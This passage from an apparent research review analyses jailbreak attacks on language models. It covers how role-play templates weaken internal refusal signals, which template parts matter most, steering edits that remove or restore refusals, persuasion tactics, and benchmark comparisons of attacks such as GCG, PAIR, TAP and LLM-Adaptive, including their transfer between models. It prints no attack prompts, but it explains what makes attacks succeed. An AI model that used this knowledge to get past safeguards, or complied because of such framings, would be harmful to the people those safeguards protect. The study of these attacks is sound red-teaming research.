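$$r=\mu^{\text{plain}}_{\text{harmful}}-\mu^{\text{plain}}_{\text{benign}},\qquad \delta=\mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{harmful}}-\mu^{\text{template}}_{\text{benign}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\langle\delta,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

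The score *ρ* is 1 if the template leaves the contrast as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 if nothing remains along that direction.

When the template removed the refusal on AdvBench, the score in the later layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. Qwen3 never refused under any template, so it has no refusals to compare, but its scores for successful templates were similar, at 0.76 at the request and 0.07 before the answer.

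Chowdhury and colleagues call the pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is their proposed link between the model's internal contrast between harmful and benign requests and its refusal. Most of the weakening comes from the contrast getting smaller, although it also changes direction. In Qwen2.5 on AdvBench, the contrast before the answer shrank to 17% of its original length, and its cosine with the original direction was 0.53, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Together, these changes left about 9% of the contrast's original length along its original direction.

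Some of the groups behind these averages were small. With the academic template, Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests and stopped refusing 453. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis with a shared reference and without the smallest groups, and the gap remained on both sets of requests.

The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, though one template raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.5% to 34.2%. Automatically generated role-play prompts modelled on GUARD produced it too. With three prompts per request, they succeeded on 46% to 62% of 50 requests, and the score fell from 0.88 to 0.94 at the request to 0.05 to 0.09 before the answer. This is the study's only evidence on automatically generated prompts.

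Part of the high score at the request is expected, because a language model reads from left to right and instructions placed after the request cannot change the request's hidden states. Only the persona and the scene, which come earlier, could have changed them. This objection applies less to Zhao and colleagues' measurement, which they took at the end of the user's message, after any closing instructions. On the two Llama models, that measurement still marked every successful template as harmful.

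For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short, standard system message and the templated requests did not, so the missing message is a second possible cause of the fall in refusals. Gemma's format does not accept a system message, so neither of its conditions had one, and it showed the same internal pattern. A separate experiment on the parts of a template kept the system message constant, and refusals still fell sharply.

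### Which parts of a template matter

For that experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each template into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions that set the task, rules and output format. They tested all eight combinations, from the bare request to the full template, on 457 requests. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. A response counted as a success if a judge found that it gave concrete help, even partial, towards a harmful goal. The last column gives successes as a share of responses that were not refusals.

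| Parts present | Refused | Succeeded | Succeeded, among those that did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 63% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 66% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 54% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 75% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 66% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 85% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 86% |
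| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 84% |

No part was very effective alone, but any two together succeeded on at least half of the requests. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised success by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4 percentage points.

The last figure understates how useful the persona is. In the three-model averages, the persona added 31.2 points to the scenario alone and 24.5 to the closing instructions alone. It adds less when both are present, partly because together they already succeed on two-thirds of requests, which leaves less to gain. A loop that tests one change at a time could therefore discard a persona that would have helped in a different scenario, or keep one that no longer matters.

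The last column is relevant to what happens after the model doesn't refuse. Combining a scenario with a persona led to almost the same refusal rate as combining it with closing instructions, but the success rate was 50.5% with the persona and 65.8% with the closing instructions. Combinations with closing instructions succeeded in 75% to 86% of the responses that were not refusals, compared with 54% to 66% for those without. The closing instructions may therefore help the model go from agreeing to answering, much as TASO's refined directions seemed to do on Llama-2-7B. The comparison is only rough, because each combination gets past refusal on a different set of requests, and the judge saw only the first 256 tokens of each response.

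The judge also marked 9,302 of its 58,496 verdicts across all four models as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that even if every uncertain or ambiguous verdict were wrong in the least favourable way, adding the scenario to the closing instructions would still gain at least 9.9 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario would gain at least 17.9. The persona's 12.4-point gain could be anything from a loss of 26.5 to a gain of 46.3, so its contribution to a full template is much less certain than those of the other two.

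### Restoring the refusal

A weak signal before the answer could be a side effect of some other change that causes the model to comply. To test whether the model's internal state at that point affects the response, Chowdhury and colleagues edited it without changing the prompt. They added back the difference between the plain contrast and the weakened one. At the best settings, this raised refusals to 100% for many combinations of model and template, but it was less reliable for others. On Qwen3, the best edit raised refusals by about 99 points for the security exercise but only 0.2 points for the military briefing.

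They also did the reverse, removing the plain contrast's direction from requests that had no template. In the strongest case, the model stopped refusing 96.8% of the requests it had refused before. In both experiments, they built and tested the edit on the same requests, so the results show where the state has an effect but not how well the edit would work on new requests.

In a further test, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the state of a prompt with both scenario and closing instructions towards the average state without the scenario. They used different requests to build the shift and to test it. The table shows the effects on 258 harmful AdvBench requests and their benign counterparts.

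| Target model | Fall in harmful answers | Rise in refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.7 points | 87.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 points | 33.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.2 points | 0.3 points |

The edit reduced harmful answers most on the models where it also caused the most needless refusals. It seems to have made the models refuse more in general instead of restoring their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. In the bookshop example, the chatbot would stop revealing endings because it would refuse nearly all questions about novels.

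A narrower edit avoided most of that side effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, with their outputs from a prompt without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads did not have this effect. Copying the three heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into one without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads account for part of the scenario's effect.

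Even so, it is hard to say that the edit left useful behaviour intact, because there was little to preserve. A template can spoil ordinary answers as well as remove refusals. With the scenario and closing instructions in place, only 14.3% of Llama's responses to benign requests were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off topic.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested their suspicion that the three heads distinguish an instruction to carry out an activity from an instruction to analyse it. Swapping head outputs between the two kinds of prompt changed the responses, but so did swapping them between different wordings of the same instruction. The heads affect refusal, but their function is still unknown.

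### Persona as a direction

The experiments above treat a persona as text. Other researchers have looked for it as a direction in the model's hidden states, and the largest of these studies measured those states while the model was responding.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded each model's average internal state over all the tokens it wrote. Across roles, these states varied most along a line from characters like the default assistant to theatrical and fantastical ones. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average state of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. A similar pattern appeared in a base model, so the ability to take on such characters seems to come largely from pre-training.

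They tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona written to encourage harmful answers. These drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and outright refusals rose only slightly.

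Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts its later behaviour. They had the model play a role while answering an unrelated question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default persona makes harmful behaviour possible, while the new character determines whether it happens. Limiting how far a model can drift cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, which has made the axis a basis for defences.

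A persona direction can also remove refusals without any role-play in the prompt. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant character and added it to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. The direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so it did not simply cancel refusal. It was also nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis (cosine 0.10), which suggests that a model can become more compliant without becoming much less like its usual self.

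Zhong and Li propose that the persona acts late in the network, after the model has computed a refusal but before that refusal affects the output. Adding the refusal direction in an early layer did not bring refusals back, while adding it in later layers restored them to between 43% and 66%. Removing the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it restored refusals to 96.8%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it largely undoes the edit. Removing it two layers later is a better test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

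Removing refusals produced few good answers. More than half of the steered responses were incoherent or only partly harmful, and a classifier that scores how useful a harmful answer is gave an average of 7%. Adding a compliant persona inside the model therefore does little to guide the rest of the response, as with a token suffix that forces agreement.

The internal studies above all used transformers, which pass information between tokens by attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Bosco and Srinivasan found that refusal has a similar representation in a state-space model, which passes information along in a running summary instead. They carried the refusal direction from a transformer into the state-space model using a rotation, which can turn one model's space of hidden states but not reshape it. When they removed that direction, the state-space model answered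 requests it would otherwise refuse, while removing a random direction of the same size had much less effect. This finding does not show whether a compliant persona would also suppress refusal in such a model.

### Persuasion without a character

Role-play is one way to change the social setting of a request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School tested other ways on more recent models, without looking inside them. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, for help making regulated substances. For each of seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that applied the principle and a control of similar length and tone that did not.

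Meincke and colleagues ran each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven persuasion principles and two prompts 500 times, for 126,000 conversations. A language model rated each response as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The researchers chose substances from a range where the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the results measure how much persuasion changes compliance but not how often these models comply in general.

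Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. The table shows each principle.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Having agreed to a related, easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The standing of the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
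| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 24% | 31% |

All seven principles raised compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, but it needs an earlier exchange, so it is not a template. Without commitment, the average increase was about 12 points.

Compliance in the control conditions ranged from 19% to 57%, although all of them asked the same models for the same substances. The control for commitment made the request without a scene and got 47% compliance. The controls for authority, liking and unity gave the model a role and a small scene, and got only 19% to 25%. Another control that assigned a role reached 57%, so roles do not always lower compliance. The results show that an unpersuasive scene can get less compliance than no scene, which is consistent with the small effect of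 a persona alone in the experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues.

The group's earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), had found a rise from about 33% to 72% on GPT-4o mini. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in 2026 partly to harder requests and partly to the newer models' reasoning, in which they sometimes noted the attempt at persuasion. The group suggests the remaining effect arises because models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and favour their own group, and human feedback then rewards agreeable answers. This explanation is close to competing objectives, with social habits added to what the model learned in pre-training. Their experiment cannot test the explanation, because they compared prompts and did not vary the training.

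### Before the first token and after it

Most of the internal measurements in these studies are taken just before the model starts writing, so they best explain how a response opens. A template weakens the signal that normally leads to a refusal, and shallow alignment means that once a model starts to comply, little may stop it later. The GCG suffixes that researchers traced in a small Gemma model also acted largely through the formatting tokens before the answer, so templates and suffixes may affect the same place by different means.

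Restoring a refusal by editing that place does not show that the template stops mattering afterwards, because a model that refuses at the start never reaches the part of the answer that the template might have guided. The measurements on Qwen3 with reasoning turned on have the same limit. The templates still succeeded on about nine in ten requests, but Chowdhury and colleagues read the model's state before the reasoning began, so they could not see whether the model kept drawing on the scene as it reasoned.

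Lu and colleagues offer better evidence about the whole answer, because they averaged the model's state over every token of the response and steered at every token. When they steered a model back towards its default persona, it often answered the same question differently instead of refusing, so persona affects what the model says as well as whether it is willing to answer. But because they averaged over the response, we can't tell whether the template maintains the persona throughout, or whether the opening sets it and the model then stays consistent with its own text.

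To separate these, researchers would have to edit the state only after the answer has started, or measure the harmful-benign contrast at each token of the answer. Repeating the measurements on each revision from a refinement loop would also help. Chowdhury and colleagues used four fixed templates and a small set of automatic prompts, so it is unclear whether a loop succeeds by weakening the signal before the answer further with each revision, or by improving what the model writes once that signal is already weak.

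## Do templates succeed more often than token-level attacks?

Neither kind of attack succeeds more often on every model. On open models with strict safety training, the best token-level attacks succeeded several times as often as most templates. On models with looser training, the two were close, and on one model trained specifically to resist token suffixes, templates did far better. An attacker who sees only the text of the replies cannot run a token-level search on the target.

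These answers come from tests that ran many attacks under the same conditions, which few papers do. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups across ten earlier papers on automated jailbreaks.

### How HarmBench compares attacks

HarmBench is a set of 510 requests with a fixed procedure for testing attacks with them. Its developers wrote the requests from a summary of four AI companies' usage policies and left out requests that many people might make for good reasons. Most comparisons use the 200 "standard" requests, which are short and self-contained. Another 100 come with a passage of supporting text, 100 ask for copyrighted work and 110 include an image.

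The test has three steps:

1. The attack produces a prompt for each request.
2. The target model writes 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, so a prompt gets the same response every time.
3. A classifier compares the response with the request and counts a success if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to.

The second step prevents an attack from scoring well only because it had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method, which varied the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. The paper's method could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG had one. A request that works in 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392.

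To see how much repetition achieves alone, they sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a setting that made the responses highly varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison on the same requests, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, which must have raised the success rate. Even so, an attack that gets 50 tries should have to do better than sampling 50 responses to the unmodified request.

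In the third step, a response can count as a success even if its content is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its ability, so HarmBench scores do not measure how much a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of the answers.

### Why a list of refusal phrases is a poor judge

Many early papers judged responses by checking for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". For the bookshop chatbot, this check would count a paragraph about opening hours as a successful attack and "I'm sorry to spoil it, but the sisters reconcile" as a failed one.

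Mazeika and colleagues measured these errors with three sets of difficult responses. The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Type of response | Word list | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses first, then complies | 45.2% | 95.7% |
| Harmless paragraph on another subject | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Harmful answer to a different request | 35.2% | 93.4% |

The word list was less accurate than random guessing on all three sets. On ordinary responses labelled by people, the word list matched the human labels 69.9% of the time and the classifier 93.2%. Changing how many tokens the target model wrote also changed the success rate measured with the word list by up to 30%, probably because a longer response gives a refusal phrase more chances to appear.

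The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. Researchers can download it, so it will not change without warning as a commercial model might. A second classifier is available for methods that use a judge during their search, such as PAIR and TAP. Otherwise, these methods could optimise their prompts against the same classifier that later grades them.

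Even a good judge can favour one family of attacks. If *α* is an attack's true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a template and a token suffix both truly succeed 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the real successes. If it also accepts 5% of the template's failures and 20% of the suffix's, the measured rates are 22% and 34%.

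Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes cause more of these errors, because the suffixes can make a model write irrelevant text that a judge mistakes for an answer. In one study, a judge accepted responses that consisted only of markers for unknown text or the end of the text. Mazeika and colleagues report their classifier's accuracy by kind of request but not by attack, so the size of any such bias in HarmBench results is unknown.

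### Twelve open models from 2023 and early 2024

Wang and colleagues compared TASO with 17 other methods on HarmBench's standard requests. The table shows each main method's average success rate across up to 12 open models, and its rate on Llama-2-7B, one of the most strictly trained.

| Method | What it searches | Average | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASO | Template and token suffix | 92.0% | 88.0% |
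| AutoDAN-Turbo | Template | 72.3% | 36.6% |
| GCG | Token suffix | 70.7% | 43.9% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Template | 60.1% | 2.4% |
| TAP | Template | 57.9% | 7.3% |
| AutoPrompt | Token suffix | 52.7% | 7.3% |
| PAIR | Template | 49.0% | 9.8% |
| Hand-written templates | Nothing | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| UAT, PEZ and GBDA | Token suffix | 30% to 32% | 0% to 2.4% |
| Unmodified requests | Nothing | 25.4% | 0.0% |
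| PAP | Nothing | 18.2% | 0.5% |

Success rates differ more within each family of attacks than between the two families' best attacks. Three older token-level attacks did little better than sending the request unchanged, so GCG's score is a poor indicator of how well token-level attacks work in general.

### Why the averages mislead

The averages for GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo each cover ten models, but only nine are the same. GCG has no result for Qwen-72B or Mixtral, and AutoDAN-Turbo has none for Mistral-7B or Mixtral. On the nine shared models, AutoDAN-Turbo averages 71.6% and GCG 67.7%.

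Wang and colleagues ran only TASO themselves and copied the other results from the HarmBench and AutoDAN-Turbo papers. The row for the model SOLAR appears to be wrong, because the figures copied from HarmBench match that benchmark's results for requests with supporting text, which are easier to jailbreak. Without SOLAR, AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over GCG falls to about 1.6 points.

The copied results also seem to come from a small part of HarmBench. GCG's 43.9% on Llama-2-7B equals 18 successes out of 41, which matches the result implied by HarmBench's published totals for the standard requests it reserves for developing new methods. With so few requests, the true rate could be from about 30% to 59%. On all 200 standard requests, GCG succeeded on 34.5%, PAIR on 7.5% and AutoDAN on 0.5%. The order is the same, but GCG's lead in percentage points is smaller.

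PAP ranks below unmodified requests partly because of how HarmBench counts successes. On Vicuna-7B, PAP scored 16.4% and unmodified requests 21.5%. PAP writes five prompts for each request, and HarmBench averages over all five, while GCG, PAIR and TAP each submit one final prompt. If PAP's five attempts succeeded independently, at least one would work on up to 59% of requests.

The HarmBench results may also understate how often template methods succeed. To reduce costs, Mazeika and colleagues used the open model Mixtral in place of the commercial models that some methods use as attacker or judge, and they acknowledge that this can make the methods less effective.

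### How safety training changes the ranking

HarmBench's results allow a fairer comparison because they include enough models to group by training. The table gives average success rates on the 200 standard requests, calculated from those results, and every figure in a column covers the same models. Meta trained the Llama 2 models through several rounds of human attacks. The second group had some safety training or learned from the conversations of models with such training. The third group had little or no safety training. Mazeika and colleagues trained the R2D2 model specifically against GCG.

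| Method | Llama 2 (three models) | Vicuna, Baichuan 2 and Qwen (six) | Mistral, OpenChat, SOLAR and Zephyr (four) | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32.8% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.5% | 77.2% | 95.1% | 10.5% |
| TAP | 8.0% | 66.9% | 81.1% | 76.5% |
| PAIR | 10.0% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 57.5% |
| Unmodified requests | 0.2% | 13.0% | 63.4% | 1.0% |

GCG's overall lead over AutoDAN comes mostly from Llama 2, where AutoDAN almost never worked. AutoDAN did better on the least protected models, but unmodified requests already succeeded 63% of the time on those models, which left less room for any attack to raise the rate.

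Readable text may still work on Llama 2, even though AutoDAN failed there. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo, which learns strategies over very many attempts, averaged 37.9% on the same three models, and GCG averaged 34.2%. PAIR and TAP used far smaller budgets.

The ranking reverses on R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B while GCG kept attacking it. They trained it to make GCG's target phrase less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. GCG's success rate was 90.5% on Zephyr, which comes from the same base model without this training, and zero on R2D2. TAP's was 83.0% on Zephyr and 76.5% on R2D2.

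AutoDAN also failed on most requests against R2D2, perhaps because it searches for the same kind of opening as GCG. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Stochastic Few-Shot still succeeded on 47% of requests even though it uses the probability of a target phrase to choose examples for an attacker model.

A model's size mattered much less than its training. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and resistance to attack within six families of models ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

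Average success rates on the Llama 2 models also rose when requests came with supporting text, to 61% for GCG, 25% for PAIR and 26% for TAP. These requests are arguably more serious because they are harder to answer with a search engine. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for each of 20 such requests and could answer none of them, but could answer half of the requests sampled from the older AdvBench collection.

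### Thirteen attacks in a 2026 benchmark

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o scored the responses, Llama Guard gave a second opinion, and people settled disagreements. The benchmark does not include GCG. Its only attack guided by token probabilities is LLM-Adaptive (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion), which tests both families together because it adds a token suffix found by random search to a hand-written template.

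The table shows eight of the attacks. The first success column averages five open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the second averages four newer closed models (o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max). The spread is how much results varied when the researchers repeated the attack. Costs are per request on Llama-3-8B and include the use of any attacker model.

| Attack | What it does | Open models and GPT-3.5 | Newer closed models | Spread | Tokens | Seconds |
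|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Fixed template with a searched suffix | 95.5% | 1.3% | 0.03 | 444,005 | 668 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewords the request and sets it inside another task | 81.6% | 43.8% | 0.44 | 5,682 | 48 |
| GPTFuzzer | Alters hand-written templates | 72.1% | 22.4% | 0.24 | 15,959 | 121 |
| ActorBreaker | Builds up to the request over several turns | 71.3% | 46.6% | 0.15 | 81,789 | 336 |
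| CodeAttacker | Presents the request as a coding task | 62.3% | 42.6% | 0.06 | 889 | 15 |
| PAIR | Revises a prompt after each reply | 61.5% | 33.1% | 0.31 | 74,162 | 112 |
| PAP | Applies persuasion techniques | 61.0% | 30.0% | 0.20 | 13,790 | 48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Applies learned strategies | 53.5% | 20.3% | 0.12 | 57,205 | 428 |

The other five attacks, which mostly scramble, encode, split or translate the request, averaged between 18% and 42% across all ten models.

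LLM-Adaptive's average success rate was 57.7%, but it succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests on six models and 0% to 5% on the other four. Every template method in the table also did worse on the newer closed models, but none dropped as much.

Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates to better safety training. Limited access may also have contributed, because the search has to run on a substitute model when a service doesn't return token probabilities.

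At least one of the zeros is doubtful. Xu and colleagues wrote a second set of requests to check whether newer models had seen HarmBench during training. On that set, LLM-Adaptive's success on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%, and ReNeLLM's from 0% to 66%. Jumps this large on one model suggest a problem with the first test rather than strong resistance, so both attacks' averages on the newer models are probably too low.

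### Stability and cost

To measure stability, Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions with each attack and recorded the results as successes or failures. For a question where a share *p* of the ten prompts succeeded, the spread is

$$\beta=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The spread is zero if all ten succeed or all ten fail, and it peaks at 0.5 when half succeed. A low spread therefore means an attack is consistent, but not that it is effective. One attack that makes small random changes to the text had a spread of only 0.16 but was the least successful of the 13.

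LLM-Adaptive gave mixed results on one question out of 12, PAIR on nine and ReNeLLM on all 12. Xu and colleagues treat this as a weakness of methods that let a language model rewrite the prompt freely. It matters less to an attacker who can retry, because an attack that works half the time will soon succeed, while a stable attack that fails on a request will probably keep failing.

On Llama-3-8B, LLM-Adaptive used about six times as many tokens as PAIR but succeeded on 97% of requests, compared with 37% for PAIR. Dividing tokens used by success rate gives roughly 458,000 tokens per success for LLM-Adaptive and 200,000 for PAIR, a difference closer to a factor of two. ReNeLLM needed under 9,000 by the same calculation, so the choice of template method affects token use more than the choice between template and token-level attacks.

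### What each method needs and produces

The table compares the main kinds of search by the access they need, the work they take and the input they produce.

| Method | Access to the target model | Work per request | Input | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | About 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model | Request and unreadable suffix | Agrees, then gives an irrelevant or broken answer |
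| Random search for a suffix | Token probabilities | About 11 minutes on Llama-3-8B | Readable template and unreadable suffix | Cannot make the target opening likely |
| AutoDAN | Probability of a set opening, usually from an open model | Up to about 1,600 scorings | Readable prompt | Refusal at the start |
| PAIR and TAP | Replies | Tens of queries; about 2 minutes for PAIR | Readable prompt | Refusal, or an answer to a changed question |
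| PAP | None while writing the prompts | Five prompts in under a minute | Readable prompt | Refusal |

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100, a processor built for AI work. The PAIR team estimated several times longer, so the time depends heavily on the software.

The two families also differ in who can observe the search. GCG runs on a copy of the model that the attacker controls, where no outside company sees the failed attempts. PAIR and TAP send every failed attempt to the target model, so the provider of a commercial service can notice the pattern even if each prompt reads like ordinary text.

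The two kinds of attack also tend to fail in different ways. A token suffix often gets the model to agree without answering, while PAIR's rewriting can produce a coherent but wrong answer.

### How access decides which attack works

An attacker who has an open model's weights can use templates, token-level attacks or both, and combining them worked best. Two combined attacks, TASO and LLM-Adaptive, averaged success rates of 92.0% on the 12 older models and 95.5% on the open models and GPT-3.5, respectively. Templates alone came close to GCG on loosely trained models and beat it on R2D2, the only model in HarmBench trained against a token-level attack.

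When an attacker sees only the target's replies, template methods are the only ones that can search directly on the target. Against the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, HarmBench reports success rates of 41.7% for TAP and 39.0% for PAIR, compared with 7.0% for unmodified requests. GCG could attack that model only with suffixes made on open models, which succeeded 21.0% of the time. Direct search was much less successful against Claude 2, which Anthropic served with additional filters, with TAP and PAIR each succeeding on 2% of requests.

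Access to token probabilities falls between these cases. Wang and colleagues replaced TASO's gradient search with a random search guided by the probabilities that OpenAI's API returned. The modified attack succeeded on 88% and 92% of 50 requests on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on eight of ten requests on GPT-4 Turbo. A provider can prevent this search on its own model by no longer returning probabilities, but PAIR and TAP would still work.

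## Do templates transfer better between models?

Templates have transferred better than token suffixes in most published comparisons, but those comparisons usually changed several things at once. The advantage is smaller when both kinds of attack are tested on models that neither was made on, and suffixes did better on a few strictly trained models.

Transfer matters most to token-level attackers, who depend on it to reach models whose weights they don't have. For template methods, it mainly saves queries to the target.

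### Transfer and universality

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets one bookshop's chatbot to reveal the ending of any novel. The prompt is universal, because it works for many requests. If it also works on a chatbot built on another company's model, it transfers. A prompt can have one of these properties without the other.

Few token suffixes both work across many requests and transfer between models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers generated 100 GCG suffixes, each for one request, and found one that worked well across a wide range of requests. They wanted to study more suffixes and models, but had trouble finding suffixes that were both universal and transferable, so they analysed a single suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat.

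Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, optimised strings on Llama-3-8B with 20 requests from HarmBench and then tried them on other requests. On Llama-3-8B, the strings succeeded on 85.2% of the 200 standard HarmBench requests and 75.1% of a separate set that other researchers had collected from real attacks. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they succeeded on 72.2% of the HarmBench requests but only 10.9% of the others. The strings therefore worked on most requests in both sets on the model they were made for, but how well they transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo depended heavily on the requests.

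### The early comparisons

GCG became known for transfer in 2023, when Zou and colleagues made suffixes on open models and used them against closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites success rates for those attacks of over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Later tests found much lower rates. In HarmBench, transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 14.0% of standard requests with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 11.0% with Claude 1, though the suffixes, requests and judges differed from those in the 2023 work.

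Chao and colleagues compared how well PAIR and GCG transfer by taking the prompts each method had found on Vicuna and sending them to other models. PAIR's prompts worked more often than GCG's on every model except GPT-3.5. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which includes the PAIR research, presents the same comparison.

The comparison has the same weakness as a conditional success rate. It counts only prompts that had already succeeded on the source model, so each method's result covers a different set of requests.

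### How HarmBench made its transfer versions

The HarmBench figures collected by Wang and colleagues seem to favour templates more clearly. GCG averaged 70.7% when it searched on the target model and 57.5% in its transfer version, while TAP rose from 57.9% to 61.4%. However, Mazeika and colleagues made the two transfer versions differently.

For GCG, they optimised a single suffix for many requests on four models at once, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. For TAP, they ran the usual search for each request, with GPT-4 as both target and judge, and reused the resulting prompts on other models. Unlike the TAP prompts, the GCG suffix therefore had to work for many requests as well as transfer between models.

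HarmBench also includes a universal version of GCG that searches on the target model itself, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives averages on the 200 standard requests, calculated from the published results. It covers the 15 open models that have results for every method and were not source models for either transfer version.

| Attack | Where the search ran | What it produced | Average success |
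|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified requests | Nowhere | Nothing | 35.1% |
| GCG | The target | A suffix for each request | 71.6% |
| GCG | The target | A suffix for many requests | 61.3% |
| GCG | Four other models | A suffix for many requests | 61.7% |
| TAP | The target | A prompt for each request | 71.3% |
| TAP | GPT-4 | A prompt for each request | 73.5% |

GCG's success rate was about ten points lower when one suffix had to work for many requests. Making that suffix on other models didn't lower the rate further on average, but the transferred suffix did much worse than one made on the target for the two larger Qwen and Baichuan models in this group, and much better for the Orca 2 models. On Orca 2 7B it succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for suffixes that GCG made separately for each request.

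A change of judge could also explain TAP's improvement. The direct search used the cheaper Mixtral as judge, while the transfer version used GPT-4. The effect of that change is probably clearest on the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, where the transfer prompts succeeded on 81.9% of requests and the direct search on 41.7%. Better feedback during the search, or a closer match between GPT-4 versions, could explain a gap that large.

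TAP's transfer version still leads GCG's by about 12 points on these 15 models. The lead falls to about 8 points without R2D2, which resists GCG. Some of the remaining lead may arise because one GCG suffix has to work for many requests. HarmBench doesn't test how well GCG suffixes transfer when they are made separately for each request.

### The transfer measurements of 2026

Xu and colleagues measured transfer for 13 attacks under one procedure. They made prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tried them on three targets (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). If *S* is 1 when a prompt succeeds on the target and 0 when it fails, the transfer rate *η* and the transfer ratio *γ* are

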